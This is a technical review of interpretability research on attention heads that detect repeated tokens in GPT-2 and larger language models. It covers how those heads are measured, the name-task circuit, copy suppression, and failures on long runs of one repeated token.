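A head that attends from one "John" to another might be responding to names, or to the grammar of the sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their heads on text without meaning. They drew 100 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and repeated the whole sequence, which gives 200 tokens. A head's duplicate score is its average attention from each token in the second half to the same token in the first half:

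D = (A(101, 1) + A(102, 2) + … + A(200, 100)) / 100

Tokens rarely repeat by chance within the first half (about one matching pair per ten sequences), so nearly every token in the second half has exactly one earlier copy. A head that spread its attention evenly would score below 0.01. A head that split its attention between the earlier copy and the current position, as in the worked example above, would score close to 0.5. An induction head gets a low score because it attends to the position after the earlier copy.

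L0H1 and L3H0 had two of the three highest duplicate scores in the model, which is good evidence that they respond to repeats in general. L0H10 did not stand out. Its response seems to depend on the repeated token being a name, and random tokens are rarely names.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) repeated the measurement with 128 random sequences. Three heads scored far above all the others, and the high scores were mostly in early layers. Scores for previous-token and induction heads fell off more gradually. Duplicate-token heads are thus a fairly distinct group by this measure, while the other two groups have less clear boundaries.

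Balogh also ran the procedure and ranked L0H5 first, L0H1 second and L1H11 fourth. L0H5 is not in the circuit for the name task, so a head can respond strongly to repeats without contributing measurably to a task that depends on them. Balogh ranked L3H0 50th of 144 heads, which is hard to reconcile with its top-three ranking in 2022.

The duplicate score has two weaknesses. Every token in the second half is a repeat, so the score measures hits but not false positives. The earlier copy is also always exactly 100 positions back, so a head that attended 100 positions back regardless of the tokens would get a perfect score. Training on ordinary text is unlikely to produce such a head, but the score alone cannot rule it out. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) addresses the second weakness with a probe that shuffles the tokens, so that the distance between copies varies.

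### Testing every head on matched sentences

Balogh began with the heads instead of a task and tested all 144 of them in GPT-2 small. He wrote 100 sets of three sentences. In the doctor sentence's set, the first version repeats "doctor", the second has no repeated content word, and the third has "physician" in place of the second "doctor". The third version tests responses to synonyms. The first two give three measurements for each head:

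- Hit attention is the average attention from a repeated token to its first occurrence.
- Selectivity is hit attention divided by a baseline, the average attention from an unrepeated token to a random earlier position.
- The miss rate is the share of repeated tokens that give less than 0.01 of their attention to the first occurrence.

A head passed if its selectivity was above 3, its miss rate below 10% and its hit attention above 0.05. Four heads did. Balogh later withdrew L3H0 after a control experiment, which leaves these three:

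| Head | Hit attention | Baseline | Selectivity (95% interval) | Miss rate | Selectivity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 0.478 | 0.003 | 146 (105–201) | 0% | 49.3 |
| L0H5 | 0.452 | 0.006 | 74 (54–101) | 0% | 53.8 |
| L1H11 | 0.478 | 0.009 | 53 (47–59) | 0% | 22.6 |

The exact cut-off for selectivity hardly matters, since the fifth-highest head reached only 2.7. None of the three heads met Balogh's criteria for induction or previous-token heads.

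The differences in selectivity between the three heads are easy to overinterpret. L0H1 is almost three times as selective as L1H11, but both give a repeated token's first occurrence the same share of attention. The difference comes entirely from the baseline, which is 0.3% for L0H1 and 0.9% for L1H11. With baselines this small, a change of half a percentage point can halve the ratio.

The miss rate of zero is also limited evidence, because on sentences this short a head can avoid misses without detecting anything. The second "doctor" is the eighth word of its sentence, so a head that spread its attention evenly over all eight positions would give the first "doctor" 0.125, far above the 0.01 cutoff for a miss. The low baseline is stronger evidence, because it shows that these heads do not spread their attention evenly.

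Balogh also ran the heads on longer natural text, which is a harder test. The 761 passages came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and had up to 256 tokens each, which gave 35,998 pairs of a token's first and second occurrences. Evenly spread attention falls below 0.01 after the hundredth position, so the miss rate is more informative here, and it was still 0.0% for all three heads. Selectivity fell to between 23 and 54, compared with an average of 0.6 for other heads in the same layers. Balogh attributes the fall to the frequent repetition of very common words such as "the".

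L0H5 overtook L0H1 on these passages. This fits the known behavior of the two heads, since attention fades quickly with distance in L0H1 and only slightly in L0H5. The difference is barely noticeable in a sentence of a dozen words.

Balogh also tested a model with the same architecture and random weights. None of its heads passed, so the behaviour comes from training. But this control can't be used to distinguish between kinds of trained head. An untrained head hasn't learned to favour one earlier token over another, so any trained head with a strong preference for earlier text could stand out by comparison. L3H0 passed this control but failed a later one.

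Balogh also reran all his experiments on an ordinary processor after finding that the software could silently give wrong predictions on Apple's graphics chips. The attention values matched the original ones to four decimal places.

#### Other models

Three other models also have heads that pass the same criteria. GPT-2 medium has 3 out of 384, GPT-2 large has 27 out of 720, and Pythia-160M, a small open model from a different family, has 4 out of 144. Nearly all of these heads are in the early layers, and none are in the late layers.

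Pythia also has heads that attend to earlier copies of a token, but it encodes position by rotating its queries and keys. Such heads therefore do not depend on position vectors like GPT-2's, although their outputs may differ between the two models.

The jump to 27 heads in GPT-2 large is harder to interpret. Balogh notes that four models are too few to establish a trend with model size. He also reports the control only for GPT-2 small, where it eliminated one of the four candidates, L3H0. Some of the 27 heads may, like L3H0, attend to earlier text in general.

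#### Words other than names

Balogh argues that his heads are more general than the earlier duplicate-token heads, which Wang and colleagues had found using repeated names. He tested heads on repeated nouns, verbs, adjectives and random tokens, and combined the results into a generalisation index. His heads averaged 0.70 on this index, compared with 0.49 for a comparison group of other heads from the top 15 by duplicate score. Average attention to repeated words other than names was 0.276 for his heads and 0.099 for the comparison group.

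These figures support the claim that the heads respond to many kinds of token, but they are weaker evidence that the heads are a new type. The comparison heads mostly ranked lower on duplicate score and had already failed the screening, so their figures would be expected to be lower. Random tokens had also been part of the evidence since 2022. Balogh accepts that these are the known duplicate-token heads and presents his measurements of their errors and capacity as the new contribution.

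### Decomposing what the heads write

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to decompose the output of every attention layer in GPT-2 small and see what the heads pass on to later layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Because few features are active at once, people can often work out what each one stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

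Kissane and colleagues joined the weighted averages of values from a layer's 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, z, and trained one autoencoder per layer to approximate it:

z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is at the current position (never below zero), and b is a constant vector. Since z is made of 12 blocks, so is every direction dᵢ. The length of a block indicates how much the corresponding head contributes to the feature. Head k's share of feature i is

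h(i, k) = ‖d(i, k)‖ / (‖d(i, 1)‖ + … + ‖d(i, 12)‖)

where d(i, k) is the block of dᵢ that belongs to head k, and the bars denote length. If all heads contributed equally, each would have a share of about 8%. A feature that comes almost entirely from one head gives that head a share near 100%.

A second calculation traces a feature's activation to earlier positions. With the attention weights held fixed, z is a sum of contributions from the value vectors at those positions, so the feature's activation before the autoencoder's final threshold can be split by position too. This distinguishes repeat detection from induction. In layer 3, Kissane and colleagues found many features that activate on repeated tokens and get most of their activation from the earlier copy, whereas induction features get most of theirs from the token after that copy.

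Some of these features encode both that a token has repeated and information about the context of its first occurrence. One in layer 3 activates on a repeated token whose earlier copy came after "and" or "or". In one example, it activates on the name "Flores" in a text where "and Flores" appeared earlier.

Kissane and colleagues then listed the ten features with the highest share for each of the 144 heads and inspected them by hand. Nine of L0H5's ten features were duplicate-token features, as were eight of L3H0's. L4H7 looked like a weak, non-standard duplicate-token head. The top six features for L0H1 all represented variants of the word "of", and their list of notable heads does not include L1H11.

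The result for L0H1 conflicts with both the duplicate score and Balogh's screening, in which it ranks first or second. The method may be part of the reason, because ranking features by share favours those that depend on a single head. If L0H1 and L0H5 write a repeat signal together, that signal could be missing from L0H1's top ten. The layer 0 autoencoder also fails to capture everything the layer contributes to the name task. When Kissane and colleagues substituted its reconstruction for the layer's real output, the model's preference for the correct name dropped noticeably, although its general text prediction barely got worse.

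In 14 heads across the whole model, all ten features were closely related. Another eight heads had one or two exceptions, and four had features of exactly two kinds. Kissane and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads do several unrelated jobs. That figure depends on one person's judgement of which features belong together and on a strict standard, under which even L0H5, with nine related features out of ten, does not count as a single-purpose head.

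Ablation confirmed one case without the autoencoder. The features for L10H2 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and completes web addresses. Ablating it hurt the model's predictions on each of these tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer. For the remaining heads, unrelated features are good evidence that a head does several tasks, but ten related features are weaker evidence that it does only one, because an eleventh could be different.

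The autoencoder describes a layer's output but does not explain why the head attends where it does. *Weights Read and Write Features* applies the decomposition to a head's weights. It identified one component in the OV circuit of L3H0 that reads "John" and another that writes a "duplicate name" signal, and each had a strong causal effect on the other. This is some of the most direct evidence that a head converts a repeated token into a signal that the token is repeated, though L3H0 is also the head whose attention behaviour is most disputed.

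### Watching heads on ordinary text

All these labels may be misleading, because researchers name a head after seeing it respond to repeats on a chosen set of texts, and it may do something different on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic developed to examine heads across a broad range of text, and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a model Anthropic released in 2024.

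The tool displays the texts on which a head attends most strongly and explains individual attention scores through a calculation called QK attribution. Suppose that the activations at the current position i are a sum of features uₘ with strengths aₘ, and those at an earlier position j are a sum of features vₙ with strengths bₙ. Apart from scaling and any part that the features do not capture, the score between them is then a sum over all pairs of features:

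s(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (uₘ W_QK vₙᵀ)

The largest terms show which properties of the two positions the head matches. In an induction head that copies literally, "current token is X" at position i pairs with "token after X" at position j. In a duplicate-token head, we would expect "current token is X" at both positions.

The method can reveal matches that are not visible in the tokens. One head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The main pair of features was an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The head was performing induction on rhymes, which a test with repeated random tokens would not have detected.

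#### A head with three behaviours

Earlier work at Anthropic identified an early-layer head that helps Claude Haiku 3.5 track line width. At each line break, the head attends to the previous line break. On a wider range of text, Luger and colleagues saw the same head attend from later to earlier pieces of years and long words. For example, the model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

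To check whether the head's three behaviours were really distinct, Luger and colleagues collected its queries, keys and outputs wherever it had a large effect, and projected each set onto the few directions in which it varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three projections. The researchers treat this only as supporting evidence, because the clusters could in principle have little influence on the attention scores. A more direct test, which has not been done, would be to split the head into three parts and check whether together they reproduce the original.

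The head's line-break behaviour matches the definition of a duplicate-token head, and the head would look like one on a test set where line breaks were the only repeated tokens. That label would be accurate for the test but wrong for the head as a whole, because its behaviours on years and split words involve no repeats. Together, the three behaviours account for most of the text on which the head is active.

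Observing a head on ordinary text is not enough to define the limits of its behaviour. When Luger and colleagues tested every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Its attention patterns and QK attributions had suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999, and nothing in the examples had indicated a cut-off. A membership test could have similar gaps, for instance for rare tokens or for kinds of text that no test set includes.

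Narrow tests can also make a head look more specialised than it is. Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 had a reputation for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such questions. Luger and colleagues think that it generally helps the model repeat something from earlier in the context, and that answering multiple-choice questions is one instance of this. Similarly, researchers first found duplicate-token heads through repeated names, then saw that the strongest ones respond to arbitrary tokens.

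A head in a later layer may attend to a position because of information that an earlier head copied there, rather than because of the token itself. For example, one head in the middle of the model attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position. This can't happen with L0H1 and L0H5, because their input is only token and position vectors, but it may happen with L1H11 and L3H0, which receive the output of earlier layers.

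The WikiText check addresses part of this concern for GPT-2 small by showing that the three heads attend to repeats in natural text as well as in constructed sentences. But Balogh measured attention only from second occurrences and from unrepeated tokens to chosen positions, which does not show what else the heads do. L0H1's role in continuing sequences and its "of" features both suggest that it does more than test membership. L0H5 seems the most likely of the three to have a single main function, because it has the highest duplicate score and nine duplicate-token features out of ten.

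### Newer and larger models

There is little direct evidence about duplicate-token heads in newer models. The largest model in Balogh's study has 708 million parameters. Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder on one layer of Gemma-2B, but they report duplicate-token features only for GPT-2 small. None of the four heads that Luger and colleagues describe in detail is a duplicate-token head.

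*HeadMem* (November 2026) comes closest. It measured duplicate and induction scores for 16 retrieval heads in each of three models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Retrieval heads fetch relevant information from earlier in a long context. In Qwen2.5, when a word in a question also occurred in the earlier text, the selected heads attended to the earlier occurrence itself, which is the duplicate-token pattern.

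These measurements show that heads in larger models still match identical tokens across long stretches of text. They do not show how many heads do this, because the study selected heads for their usefulness in answering questions. These heads may also serve a different purpose, since a retrieval head that attends to an earlier copy of a token can collect what the model has stored there about the surrounding text, and may never need to signal whether the token has occurred before.

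## What does the rest of the model do with the result?

Researchers have traced the use of a repeat signal most thoroughly in the name task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. The model predicts the next word four words later, at "to", so other heads have to carry the information there.

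Wang and colleagues summarise the computation in three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the remaining one. They traced it to a circuit of 26 attention heads, where a circuit is a subset of a model's components that performs a task.

### From the second "John" to "Mary"

Two groups of heads use the detected repeat to predict "Mary". S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here "John"), in layers 7 and 8, attend from "to" to the second "John" and copy what earlier heads wrote there. Name mover heads, in layers 9 and 10, attend from "to" to an earlier name and raise that name's score. The S-inhibition heads' output changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John", which leaves "Mary" with most of the attention.

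Wang and colleagues found three name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, by path patching backwards from the output. On average, these heads give "Mary" 59% of their attention, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its score. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result into token scores, as if the head had attended only to that name. For all three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

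Path patching into the name movers' queries then identified four S-inhibition heads: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. On average, they give the second "John" 51% of their attention. When the researchers replaced these heads' contribution to the queries with values from sentences with three different names, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on either the repeated name or the position of its first occurrence. To separate the two, the researchers ran the model on altered sentences and inserted the S-inhibition heads' outputs into a run on the original sentence. An altered sentence with new names in the same places keeps the position signal but carries an unrelated name. Swapping "Mary" with the first "John" keeps the name and reverses the position signal. Making "Mary" the repeated name reverses both. The table shows the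 resulting logit differences, where a negative number means the model prefers "John".

| Position signal | Name signal: "John" | Name signal: unrelated name | Name signal: "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Reversed | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone makes the model choose the wrong name, while reversing the name signal alone does not. A simple sum fits all six results fairly well:

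logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name. The signal seems to encode relative position. When the inserted outputs came from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two "Johns", the logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57.

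The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads directly. Using sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The name signal must therefore reach the S-inhibition heads by another route, probably from the second "John", which those heads attend to. Wang and colleagues patched both groups of heads together, so the experiment does not show how much of the position signal comes from duplicate-token heads alone. They also did not check the weights to confirm that these heads copy position information.

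The circuit explains much, but not all, of the model's behaviour on this task. It keeps 87% of the logit difference when every other attention head is mean-ablated. However, a search for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently found some that left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart. The full model must therefore have other ways to do the task. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task at all if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

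### A repeat that marks what to copy

In the coloured-objects task, GPT-2 medium uses the repeated token to identify the relevant item. When a prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and then asks what colour the pencil is, the model has to copy the colour next to the first "pencil".

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* traced how the model does this. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeat at the second "pencil". Content gatherer heads, mainly L11H6, L11H7 and L12H15, then attend from the end of the prompt to the second "pencil" and to the word "color" in the question. They pass information from these tokens to mover heads, which attend to one of the colours and copy it. The content gatherers take the place of the S-inhibition heads, but direct the mover heads towards an item instead of away from one.

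To test this role, the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the relevant words in the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing a colour at random. When they blocked the same attention in randomly chosen heads in those layers, accuracy was 49.9%.

The study also repeated the name task in GPT-2 medium and found much the same circuit as in GPT-2 small. The name and coloured-objects tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads. The main difference was that the coloured-objects circuit had three content gatherers where the name circuit had three inhibition heads and a head that directly lowers the repeated name's score. The heads that read the duplicate-token heads' output therefore determine whether a repeat makes a word more or less likely.

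On the coloured-objects task, GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three colours, but it is right only about half the time. Its inhibition heads are active on this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. Replacing their output with output from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%.

The researchers then adjusted four middle-layer heads to make the circuit behave more like the one for the name task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads can evidently use a clear signal about which colours to avoid, but the model does not produce one on this task without the adjustment.

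### When both names repeat

When both names repeat, the model still chooses the right one far more often than chance, which it couldn't do if it simply discarded every repeated name. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added errors clearly come from the second "Mary" rather than from the extra sentence itself.

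Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied such prompts in more detail in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In one, "Mary was happy" comes between the trip to the store and "John gave a drink to". The logit difference across 200 prompts was 2.118, compared with 3.484 for the original task. They report that the model favours the correct name about 89% of the time. A logit difference of 2.118 implies the same probability if "Mary" and "John" are the only options, so the figure may be the model's average confidence instead of its share of correct answers, which makes it hard to compare with the 23.4% error rate. With three mentions of Mary and two of John, the logit difference was still positive, at 1.227.

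#### How the second repeat enters the circuit

Nainani and colleagues used path patching to trace how the model handles these prompts. They found the same 26 heads, plus ten connections that start from the second "Mary". The signal from the second "Mary" reaches the S-inhibition heads and pushes the prediction towards "John".

The duplicate-token heads respond to both repeats. L0H1 and L0H10 attend from the second "Mary" to the first about as strongly as from the second "John" to the first. Among the S-inhibition heads, L8H6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but L7H3 and L7H9 attend mostly to the second "John". Their preference for "John" probably explains why the model usually gets the answer right.

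The model also does better when "Mary" is the first name in the prompt. L2H2, a previous-token head whose output the induction heads use, strongly favours whichever name comes first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that this head helps determine which repeat the model suppresses, but leave the details to future work.

On these prompts, the original circuit alone outperformed the whole model, with logit differences of 2.722 for two mentions of Mary and 3.174 for three. This is an artefact of the test. To run the circuit alone, researchers mean-ablate every connection outside it, including those from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. The circuit then receives a repeat signal only for "John", so it always suppresses "John", which is the correct name to suppress. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject. When they restored the ten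 connections from the second "Mary", the logit difference fell to 1.621, which is closer to the full model's 2.118 than the original circuit's score was.

#### An incidental repeat

A 2026 replication used sentences in which the second "Mary" is part of a park's name and does not refer to a person, such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The control sentence has "Cedar Park" instead. The replication used 128 such sentence pairs, made from 8 templates and 16 pairs of names.

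At the park's name, the duplicate-token heads gave the earlier "Mary" 53–57% of their attention on average, compared with 0.1% or less in the control sentences. Yet accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one sentence in 128. The logit difference fell by 0.23 on average, which is statistically significant (p = 0.0024) but small compared with the variation between pairs (standard deviation 0.84).

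Duplication alone therefore does not cause the model to suppress a name. A duplicate-token head writes its output at the position of the repeat, and S-inhibition heads must attend to that position for the signal to affect the name movers. In the park sentences, the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", although two of them shifted partly towards "Mary". The replication included no interventions on heads, so it shows that the signal has little effect but not why.

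Grammar may be part of the explanation. In "Mary was happy", Mary is the subject of a sentence, as John is later. In "Mary Park", the name only modifies another noun. If S-inhibition heads attend to repeated subjects, repeating the name in "Mary was happy" should interfere more than repeating it in "Mary Park", and it does. Recency alone cannot explain the difference, since "John" is the last name in both kinds of prompt. But the prompts also differ in length and wording, and Wang and colleagues could not explain the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns.

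### Ablating the heads on other sentences

The name task shows what a repeat signal does in one kind of sentence. To measure the candidate heads' effect more generally, Balogh ablated them and calculated the change in perplexity on 100 sentences with repeated words and 100 without. He did the same with four induction heads for comparison. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Heads removed | Method | Change with repeats | Change without repeats |
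|---|---|---|---|
| Four candidate heads | Mean ablation | +9.3% (7.2 to 11.4) | +13.0% (10.2 to 16.1) |
| Four candidate heads | Zero ablation | +14.3% (10.4 to 18.5) | −0.3% (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| Four induction heads | Mean ablation | +1.5% (−0.3 to 3.3) | −0.1% |
| Four induction heads | Zero ablation | +151.5% | +212.2% |

With zero ablation, the candidate heads look like specialised repeat detectors, because removing them hurts performance only when there is a repeat. Mean ablation supports the opposite conclusion, because removing them that way hurts performance at least as much when there is no repeat.

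#### Why the methods disagree

Later layers may rely on a head's average output, which zero ablation removes but mean ablation preserves. This seems to be true of the induction heads, since zero-ablating them more than doubled perplexity, while mean-ablating them had almost no effect.

This does not explain why mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation on sentences without repeats. The average output may itself be misleading in those sentences. As described earlier, L0H1 and L0H5 mostly write the identity of the current token. If their output is set to zero, later layers can still read that identity from the token's embedding in the residual stream, whereas the average adds a blend of other tokens' identities to the correct one. No experiment has tested this explanation.

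Balogh treats mean ablation as more reliable than zero ablation, partly because it gave steadier results for the controls, which were randomly chosen heads from the same layers. When he zero-ablated the controls, the gap between the effects on the two kinds of sentence varied so much from one random selection to the next (a standard deviation of 2,199%) that he could not use it as a baseline. Mean-ablating them affected both kinds of sentence about equally, with a gap of −0.5% and a standard deviation of 1.7%.

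#### Evidence against a dedicated repeat detector

Mean ablation of the candidate heads raised perplexity by 13.0% on sentences without repeats, so the heads must supply information that the model uses for new words too. If they only detected repeats, they would write nearly the same output for every new token. Most tokens in short sentences are new, so the heads' average output would be close to that value, and replacing their output with the average would change little. The heads may matter more on sentences without repeats than on sentences with them, but this is less certain because the two confidence intervals overlap.

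The sentences may not separate the two conditions completely. Balogh screened the heads with sets whose no-repeat versions avoid repeating content words but can still repeat words such as "the". If he used the same sets for the ablations, some of the 13.0% could come from losing the ability to detect repeated function words.

The ablated group also included L3H0, since the group was matched in size to four induction heads and there were only three other candidates. Balogh later decided that L3H0 was not a membership-testing head, but it probably had little influence on the result. Mean-ablating L3H0 alone changed perplexity by −0.2% with repeats and −0.5% without. Mean-ablating L0H1 alone raised it by 3.8% and 5.6%, the same pattern as the whole group. However, the effect of ablating several heads together can differ from the sum of their separate effects, and the paper gives no result for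 the other three heads as a group.

A better test would replace each head's output with its output on a matching sentence in which the word does not repeat. This would remove the repeat signal and keep most of the other information. Path patching does this in the name task, so there is stronger evidence that the model uses the repeat signal there, though only for a much narrower range of sentences.

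### Copy suppression

Some later heads run a different membership test. They check whether the token the model is about to predict is already in the context and, if so, make it less likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied this behaviour in head L10H7 of GPT-2 small in *Copy Suppression* (2024).

For example, given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" by copying it from the context. L10H7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. A duplicate-token head would have no match here, because the current token, "and", has not occurred before.

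Let p be the next token that earlier layers predict at position i. Copy suppression checks whether p is in {t(1), …, t(i)}. This set includes the current token, unlike the set in the ordinary test, because predicting that token again would also be copying. Copy suppression needs a prediction from earlier layers, so it can only run late in the model, whereas L0H1 and L0H5 can compare tokens in the first layer.

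#### Evidence from the weights

McDougall and colleagues used L10H7's weights to check what the head matches. They computed the query from the vector that represents a prediction of a given token, and the keys from the vectors that represent each token in the vocabulary after the first MLP. The predicted token's own key had the highest score for 95.72% of tokens.

L10H7 seems to be specialised for predictions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score predictions, so the head could have produced this result simply by matching similar vectors. To check, the researchers also used the after-MLP vectors on both sides, as in a comparison between the current token and earlier ones, and identical tokens matched much less reliably. No comparable test of the QK circuit exists for L0H1 or L0H5.

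The OV circuit suppresses an attended token by lowering its score. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own score is among the ten that attending to it reduces most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

To see how much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. What remained preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text, measured by how far the whole distribution of predictions moved. Measured by the size of the change in prediction error, regardless of direction, the figure was 45%. Copy suppression is clearly a large part of what the head does, but the exact share depends on the measure.

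#### Effects on the name task

In the name task, L10H7 and another head, L11H10, lower the score of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and suggested that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Copy suppression explains how they lower the score. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the context, so the negative heads reduce its score, though not by enough to change the answer.

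This also helps explain why removing the name movers does so little damage. Without them, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later components to the two negative heads. An ablation can understate a head's importance because removing the head also weakens the effect of the heads that counteract it.

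Researchers do not know why training produces copy suppression. It may correct overconfidence, since L10H7 makes the model less overconfident while most other heads make it more so. McDougall and colleagues mention this as one of several hypotheses and note that the effect on confidence could be incidental.

#### Larger models

Copy suppression also occurs in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found it in Pythia models with about 6 billion parameters, and in weaker form in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion. But the name circuit may not carry over to larger models. In Llama-2, individual heads had little direct effect on the two names' scores, and there was no clear division between heads that raise the correct name and heads that lower it. The researchers conclude that Llama-2 probably does the task differently, but they did not trace how, so it is unclear whether it uses duplicate-token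 heads.

### Long runs of one token

When a text consists of one token repeated many times, a membership test returns yes at every position after the first, so it cannot help a model keep track of where it is in the run. Language models often fail on such text.

#### A run that looks like a first token

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* found that a long run of one repeated token can set off a process in Llama-2 that normally applies to the first token of a text. The first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in a later MLP respond by making that token's vector very large. Later heads then attend heavily to that token, which makes it an attention sink. In a long run, the repeated tokens attract about as much attention as a normal first token, and the model starts producing unrelated text.

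The marking works almost like a duplicate-token head in reverse. Heads in Llama-2's first layer attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive output. In a long run of one repeated token, nearly every available token is the same as the current one, so the output is again almost what a single token would produce.

The softmax explains why the text before the run does not prevent this. Suppose that five earlier tokens each score 2 points higher than a copy in the run. After n copies, the share of attention on those five tokens is

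5e² / (5e² + n)

This is 79% after 10 copies, but only 7% after 500. The study proves that, as n grows, the model's final representation of the last copy becomes the same as its representation of that token alone. The proof covers any position encoding that affects only queries and keys and leaves them bounded.

Producing a false attention sink took 450 copies in Llama-1, 1,000 in Llama-2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama-3, all models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Interventions on the responsible neurons support the explanation. Setting them to zero greatly reduced the size of the vectors for both the first token and the repeated ones. The researchers also built a patch that keeps such a neuron at its normal value on every token after the first. The patch prevented the drift in their examples and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points.

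The way the first layer marks the first token was specific to Llama-2, although the other models also had neurons that enlarge that token's vector. Even in Llama-2, repeating some words, such as "Another" and "dust", did not produce a false sink.

#### Copying repeated text

Newer and much larger models also have trouble with runs. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but often stopped too early or continued too long on strings with long runs.

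When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters. If each token held four b's, that would be 19,996 tokens, just below the researchers' limit of 20,000, so the model may never have stopped by itself. Qwen3.5 also returned nothing in 112 of its 500 attempts on strings with long runs or only one letter, but never on random strings.

Induction heads make random text easy to copy. The last few letters copied usually occur only once in the original, so a model can find them there and copy the letter that follows. In a run of b's, every position matches. The next letter is still easy to choose, but to stop at the right point, the model needs a count of the letters it has copied.

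Guo and colleagues prove that some transformers cannot do this for long runs, however wide they are. The proof covers models in which position affects only the attention scores, through an adjustment that stays constant beyond some distance. It assumes that the computer adds attention contributions one at a time and rounds after each step. With four significant digits, for example, adding 1 to 10,000 still gives 10,000. Once a run is long enough, another copy leaves every sum unchanged, so the model's prediction stays exactly the same. A model that correctly produces the last b must then produce another b, and it continues until it reaches its length limit.

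The proof does not cover models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, as many current models do. To test this method and others, the researchers trained small transformers on strings of up to 2,000 letters. The table shows how often the models copied a string of nearly that length perfectly, including the end marker, averaged over three training runs. At each step, the models received the correct preceding letters, so early mistakes could not cause later ones.

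| How the model encodes position | Random letters | Long runs of different letters | One letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Rotated queries and keys (RoPE) | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| Score penalty that grows with distance (ALiBi) | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| No position encoding, with half the heads limited to the last few tokens (Hard-ALiBi) | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
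| Position vectors added to embeddings (sinusoidal) | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Rotated values and outputs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first five models had six layers, and the last had two. Results for rotated queries and keys differed widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points around the 25.7% figure.

Rotating the values works because it changes what a head writes, not only where it attends. If a head attends to the marker at the start of the string, its output depends on how far away the marker is, and the model can use this distance to find the next letter or the end of the string without matching letters. When the researchers applied the same rotations to queries and keys instead, the two-layer model predicted all 2,000 letters of a one-letter string correctly but never predicted the end marker in the right place.

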